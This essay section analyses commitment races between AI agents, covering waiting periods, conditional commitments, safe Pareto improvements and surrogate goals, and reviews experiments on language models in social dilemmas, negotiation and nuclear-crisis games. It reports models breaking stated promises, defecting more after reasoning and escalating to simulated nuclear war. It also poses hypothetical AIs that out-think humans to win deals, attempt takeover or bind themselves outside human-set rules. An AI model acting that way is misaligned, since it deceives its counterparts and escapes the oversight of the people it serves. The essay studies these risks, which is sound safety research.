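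In the earlier contract example, careful thinking took the team three days and the AI just over four minutes. A five-minute wait would be long enough for the AI but far too short for the team. A three-day wait would let the team think carefully, but it would also let the AI do about eight years' worth of human thinking, which it could use to study the team and prepare its offers.

The AI would probably publish first in either case. A long wait would then give the humans time to discover that they were second and give way, and perhaps to suggest a better deal under the fourth rule. The wait would protect them from crashes and some of their own blunders, but the AI could still take the larger share.

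If fast agents had a shorter wait than slow ones, they could gain the stronger position just by being fast, because the third rule gives that position to the agent whose commitment binds first. If the team publishes on Monday with a three-day wait and the AI publishes on Tuesday with a five-minute wait, the AI's commitment binds two days before the team's. The system could instead rank commitments by when agents published them, but then the AI would have to wait for the team's decision anyway.

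A single waiting period long enough for people to think would heavily burden AIs that bargain only with each other. At a million times human speed, three days equals more than 8,000 years of thought, and a deal that loses its value within an hour would be impossible. AIs would then have a stronger reason to make binding commitments outside the system that imposes the wait. They could use a separate, faster system for deals that affect no humans, if they can tell in advance which deals those are.

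### Conditional commitments

Committing early is less risky for an AI if the commitment leaves the hardest choices open. In a comment on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, a reader argued that early commitment is dangerous only because the agent may be wrong about the world. An AI could therefore make its commitments depend on what it believes, and include exceptions for kinds of agent it might meet later. Rivals would then have a reason to correct its mistakes. The reader thought that people make oaths rigid because they look for excuses to break them, whereas superintelligences could predict and evaluate complicated rules.

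Kokotajlo answered that the AI still has to choose its list of exceptions early, though thinking of all the right ones might take a very long time. While doing so, it might realize that some rivals will threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception that amounts to surrender. The reader thought only a badly built AI would do that, but Kokotajlo seems right that choosing the exceptions raises the original problem again. The risk of surrender depends on how many steps of reasoning the AI takes, so thinking faster wouldn't reduce it.

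In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same. They could have added an exception for incompatible demands. But a rival that knows about the exception can demand a lot and count on the AI to back down, so each AI may prefer to leave the exception out. *Boomerang*'s third rule deals with this by letting only the later committer make its decision conditional, so both sides know which should yield.

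Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested leaving the exceptions to a "deliberation module", a trusted part of the AI that would generate and examine arguments. The AI would commit to following a bargaining procedure unless its counterpart gave reasons that convinced the module. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that the module was neither a coward nor a bully. It would have to reason from universal principles and from outcomes that different parties would naturally settle on, without considering which answer would benefit the AI most. He still wanted stronger reasons to think it safe, because other commitments had seemed good to him and then turned out to be dangerous. The reader agreed that someone should formalise the idea and check whether it guarantees anything.

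The module would make a fast AI's speed useful, since the AI could do most of its thinking after hearing the other side. But a rival could also use its own speed to search for persuasive but unsound arguments. The designers would have to decide what counts as a good reason before they knew which arguments the module would receive.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't even require players to decide how much to demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea for players who delegate a game to representatives. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players might instead agree to rule out some strategies, or tell the representatives to value outcomes differently, so that every player is guaranteed at least as much as under the default.

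More generally, let p stand for the programs the agents would have used and u(p) for an agent's payoff when they use them. A change f is a safe Pareto improvement if u(f(p)) ≥ u(p) for every agent and every p in the set under consideration. The agents don't need to know which p they would have used, or agree that it was fair.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under the improvement, both keep these demands, but if they fail to agree, each proposes that they both try to take over without doomsday devices. If the proposals match, they do that instead. If only one AI has adopted the change, the outcome is the same as without it.

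For illustration, suppose each percentage point of the successor's values is worth 1 to the AI that gets it, a takeover attempt is worth 20 to each AI on average, and doomsday is worth 0.

| Demands of A and B | Payoffs by default | Payoffs if both adopt the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 20 and 80 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| 50 and 80 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

Neither AI does worse in any row. The two still fight in the last row, so the change makes conflict less destructive without settling the dispute. The Center cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, and suggests that AIs might accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

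However, the table holds the demands fixed, and an AI may demand more if conflict is less harmful. Suppose B can demand 50 and be sure of getting it, or demand 80, which A will accept with probability q. If failure is worth nothing, as it is by default, demanding 80 is better for B only if 80q is more than 50, so q must be above 62.5%. If failure is worth 20, q only has to be above 50%. If q is 55%, the change therefore leads B to demand 80 instead of 50, and an A that holds out gets 20 instead of 50.

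A could therefore agree to take part only if B demands no more than it would have if A had refused. This protects A only if A can verify what B would have done. Even then, B might choose a demand of 80 because it expects A to take part, then stick to it even if A refuses, and A's condition would allow this. Researchers disagree about whether A should also require B's demand to be the one B would have chosen had it known from the start that A would refuse.

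*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. The paper's version also ensures that each agent gets at least what it would have got by conceding completely, which in the example is 20 for A and 50 for B. The result assumes that agents hold certain beliefs about those who opt out, and that agents commit independently of one another. The second assumption matters in a race, where an agent may hope to influence its rival by committing first. According to the Center, unpublished work suggests that the core argument holds without it, but this still needs checking.

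Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would give them something new to fight over. A 2026 summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists this as an obstacle, along with higher demands and signalling aggressiveness.

None of this removes the reward for haste. In the timing model, suppose that each AI gets 1.5 instead of nothing whenever a deal fails. Two hasty AIs then average 2.9 instead of 2, but a careful AI facing a hasty one averages only 1.95. The advantage of being hasty against a hasty rival therefore grows from 0.2 to 0.95.

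### What to settle early and what to leave for later

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. The group expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but worries that AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake before then. It plans to study when agents would choose to take part and which early decisions could prevent it. It also wants to argue to AI companies for keeping the option open where that takes little effort, test whether current models endorse rash commitments, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. About 2.5 full-time workers are currently on the project, according to *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*.

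A sensible safety rule could accidentally block an improvement. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI might later want to adopt a surrogate goal, which means giving a successor a new concern so that others threaten that instead of what the AI originally cared about. If a war had already killed the humans, nobody could approve the change. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when there is no one to consult, but someone has to think of that exception early too. The group hopes that a checklist of known risks would make such omissions less likely.

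Waiting can also prevent improvements. A surrogate goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. Otherwise, the AI will have set its demands when it had nothing to lose from threats against the surrogate goal, and rivals may not trust those demands. The Center therefore warns that efforts to stop rash commitments could also delay useful ones.

In the discussion beneath Kokotajlo's essay, DiGiovanni argued that people should mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, but make sure that something like safe Pareto improvements is in place in time. These improvements limit the damage whether or not rivals adapt to a policy of refusing unfair demands.

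DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how an AI might divide its decisions in the same way. It could make partial commitments early, such as handing its later bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, and choose its full strategy after it has thought more or found better ways to prove its commitments. In the meantime, it could refuse to look at its rival's commitments, like the blindfolded driver in Chicken, with the same risk that the rival does likewise.

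This seems the most promising use of extra thinking time among these proposals, because the AI has less to get right before it starts to deliberate. But some decisions can't wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which would otherwise dominate. If each has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, two cautious governments would prefer a guaranteed 5. Once one of them knows it will get the 10, it has little reason to sign.

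## Language models given more thinking time or a deadline

Experiments that vary how long a language model thinks before it acts provide some real evidence to compare with the timing model's invented numbers. A language model is a program that writes text, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. The length of that working is a rough measure of how many thinking steps the model took.

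More thought can improve a player's results without making the player more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game, in which a player can do better by cooperating less. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them to a common project. The game doubles all contributions and splits them equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so a selfish player does better to keep them whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if they all keep their points.

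### Cooperation

Li and Shirado first varied the number of reasoning steps in OpenAI's GPT-4o, running 100 trials for each condition. The model contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once, but only 33% of the time with 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. They then compared four models that answer at once with reasoning models from the same companies, again running 100 trials for each model in each game.

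| Without and with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

Cooperation fell in every row, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to thinking time. In the first three rows, the two models also differ in their training. The Claude row compares one model with thinking switched off and on, and the drop is small. GPT-4o's drop with extra steps is large and also comes from a single model, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. In the one example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step includes protecting the model's own interest, so the content of the steps may have caused some of the drop that they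 attribute to reasoning.

GPT-4o and o1 also played together in groups of four for ten rounds, with 100 runs of each mixture. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less, from an average of 3,932 points with only GPT-4o down to 740 with only o1. As in the timing model, the behavior that pays off for an individual leaves the group worse off, but here o1, which thinks for longer, exploits its partners. Careful thought helps both sides in the timing model only because of the assumption that two careful AIs settle on an even split.

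In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer public goods game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Models without special reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But when the researchers varied the effort setting of another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributions went up.

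| o3-mini's effort | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

At higher effort, the copies of o3-mini contributed more and earned less. If nobody had contributed or punished anyone, each copy would have received 40 tokens, which is more than the high-effort copies got. Punishment probably explains most of the loss, since each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so they are weak evidence that more thought makes o3-mini more generous, but they are still a good reason not to treat contributions as a measure of how well a group is doing.

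### Bargaining

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the closest test of thinking time in a negotiation. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. Each extra round reduces the value of the deal. GPT-5.2 played both sides at low, medium and high reasoning effort, in 240 negotiations at each level.

Every negotiation ended in a deal. The average number of rounds fell from 2.95 at low effort to 2.68 at medium and 2.53 at high. After subtracting the value lost to delay, the two sides together captured 70.7% of the greatest possible value at low effort, 76.9% at medium and 78.5% at high. Most of the gain came between low and medium effort, and the difference between medium and high could be due to chance. The buyer's share of the value fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, but this could also be due to chance.

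More thought therefore produced better play without clearly changing who got what, which is some evidence that thinking helps bargainers avoid waste. But the penalty for delay depended on the number of rounds, not on how long the model thought within a round. A negotiator could use all the thinking time its setting allowed without giving its rival a chance to act first, so the experiment left out the main pressure in a commitment race.

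More capable models behaved differently from one model thinking harder. Across the nine models that Liang and Xu tested, the strongest group took more rounds than the weakest, 3.25 against 2.75, and still created more value before the cost of delay. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. Accepting such a contract is the closest thing in these experiments to a premature commitment. However, this comparison is between different models, so it doesn't test the effect of running the same model faster.

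Li and Shirado also asked models for the smallest share of 100 points they would accept from a partner who proposes a split. GPT-4o's average answer was 10 and o1's was 7, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3's average was 10, while that of its reasoning counterpart, R1, was 22. All four models would usually have accepted a rival's demand for 75 points, which people often refuse. The models were therefore fairly close to best-responders, and reasoning did not consistently bring them closer or move them further away.

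Other evidence from such games is also weak. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) compared reasoning methods across six models. Most of the methods' apparent effects disappeared under a stricter statistical analysis, but the effects of giving the agents fair, greedy or selfless beliefs largely remained.

### Deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline, and in the other twelve the scenario set a time limit. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850, and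 all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude had a median peak of around 850 in both conditions, but it won all six of its open-ended games against other models and only two of six with deadlines.

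Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit, so a deadline did not simply make the models rush. In one, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, ordered a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. A side that is losing has little reason to hold back on the last turn, and its rival has no chance to reply. In a commitment race, by contrast, a side gains by committing early enough for its rival to see the commitment and give way.

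The models in these games rarely backed down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Committing first gains little against opponents like these. However, the simulation did not bind models to what they announced, and their actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, so an opponent could reasonably doubt a threat.

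The comparison between deadlines and open-ended play is also imperfect. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, including one about the survival of a regime and one about fear of a first strike, and these scenarios may encourage escalation by themselves. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, though 21 games is a small sample. The deadlines were also measured in turns, and each model went through the same stages of reflection and prediction on every turn. The experiment therefore shows how models act when a game is about to end, but provides little evidence of how they act with less time to think.

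Liang and Xu tested a milder kind of time pressure, a cost of delay. When they removed this cost and every mention of it from the instructions, their nine models took an average of 4.02 rounds to agree instead of 3.39, in 540 negotiations of each kind. The total value of the deals, leaving aside the cost of delay, was about the same, so time pressure made these models settle sooner without making their agreements worse.

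### Promises and binding commitments

Several experiments let models say what they will do but leave them free to do something else. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a volunteer's game, where everyone benefits if someone makes a sacrifice but each player would rather someone else made it, a GPT model broke its commitments 29% of the time on average, a Claude model 62% and a Llama model 66%. The rates varied greatly between games and over time. In a public goods game, the GPT model broke its commitment 97% of the time in the first round and 5% in the last.

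In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the experimenters assigned the promises, and models still broke them for their own gain in one-shot games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game with the same order of payoffs as Chicken, played in 100 ten-round matches for each condition. The players can exchange messages before each choice, but the messages don't commit them to anything, just as a driver who says "I will go straight" can still swerve.

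In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to bind themselves. Their agents are simpler programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. Each step of a game has three stages.

1. Each agent proposes what it will do.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, the system carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, all the agents act freely.

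An agent learns what to propose, when to commit and how to act if there is no agreement. Its training also accounts for how its proposals affect the other agents' willingness to commit. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement.

The researchers averaged their main results over ten training runs. In a prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. Agents that learned independently defected, as did agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards. A version with a mediator trained to maximize the total payoff came second. The new method also did better in a 16-step game where each agent gains by advancing toward the other's starting point, but both do better if neither does.

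In a harder game, one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and otherwise both get nothing, so no single-step plan benefits both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step. In public goods games with up to ten players, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time.

These results show that learning agents can use binding commitments to cooperate, but the rules also prevent a race to commit first. A driver who proposes to go straight is bound only if the other driver accepts the plan, so proposing first gains nothing. Designers who can impose this rule may not need to worry about which agent is faster. As with a compulsory waiting period, though, the rule works only if agents can't bind themselves outside the system.

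### Safe Pareto improvements in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested one kind of safe Pareto improvement. They tried to make a model respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an equally expensive threat against its user. In one version of one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours. In the other version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. If the owner refuses and the company burns the money, the restaurant suffers no harm.

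Instructing a model to adopt the new goal worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked best, and a method with three prompts came close. The first prompt has a model judge whether the threat is aimed at the new goal. If it is, the second has a model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and the third has a model respond to the rewritten version. The model that responds never receives the original threat, so it can't refuse merely because burning money is harmless to its user. This is a small example of withholding certain facts from the part of an AI that decides how to bargain.

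The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 other scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%. The simple instruction changed them by a little over 5% when models could reason step by step, and by more than 10% when they had to answer at once. In these scenarios, step-by-step reasoning helped the models apply an unfamiliar instruction more narrowly.

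The experiment was limited to old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers added instructions not to. They also specified the goal themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a model would think of a safe Pareto improvement or agree to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that, in its informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about such improvements, even when given substantial background material. It has not yet reported results from its planned tests.

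### A direct test

A direct test of a commitment race must let each agent bind itself irrevocably and show the other that it has done so. It must also vary the order of commitment separately from the amount of thought. None of these studies ran such a test. Liang and Xu varied the amount of thought but did not let either side bind itself first. Zhu and colleagues allowed only joint commitments and did not vary the amount of thought. Payne varied neither the amount of thought nor the order of commitment.

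In one version, two AI agents could play the demand game. The experimenters would choose at random which agent commits first and give each agent either a short or a long thinking budget. Comparing the results would show how much an agent gains from committing first and how much it gains from thinking longer in the same position.

That version can't show whether agents would rush, because the experimenters choose the order. In another version, each agent could stop thinking and commit whenever it liked. The experimenters would then make both agents ten times as fast. If the timing model is right, the agents will commit after about as many thinking steps as before, in a tenth of the time. If they use the extra speed to think for more steps, that would support the optimistic view. Repeating the test with only one agent sped up would test the case of a fast AI and a slower rival.

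The experimenters should record the number of steps before each commitment, each agent's payoff, and how often the demands collide. An agent that thinks for longer and takes 8 out of 10 has played better for itself but has not become more cooperative, whereas both agents gain if they think for longer and their demands collide less often.

A fair test also needs an unfamiliar game in which an agent that commits early misses something important. Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that commits after ten steps may already understand the game well. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* leaves out the game's name, but that may not prevent this.
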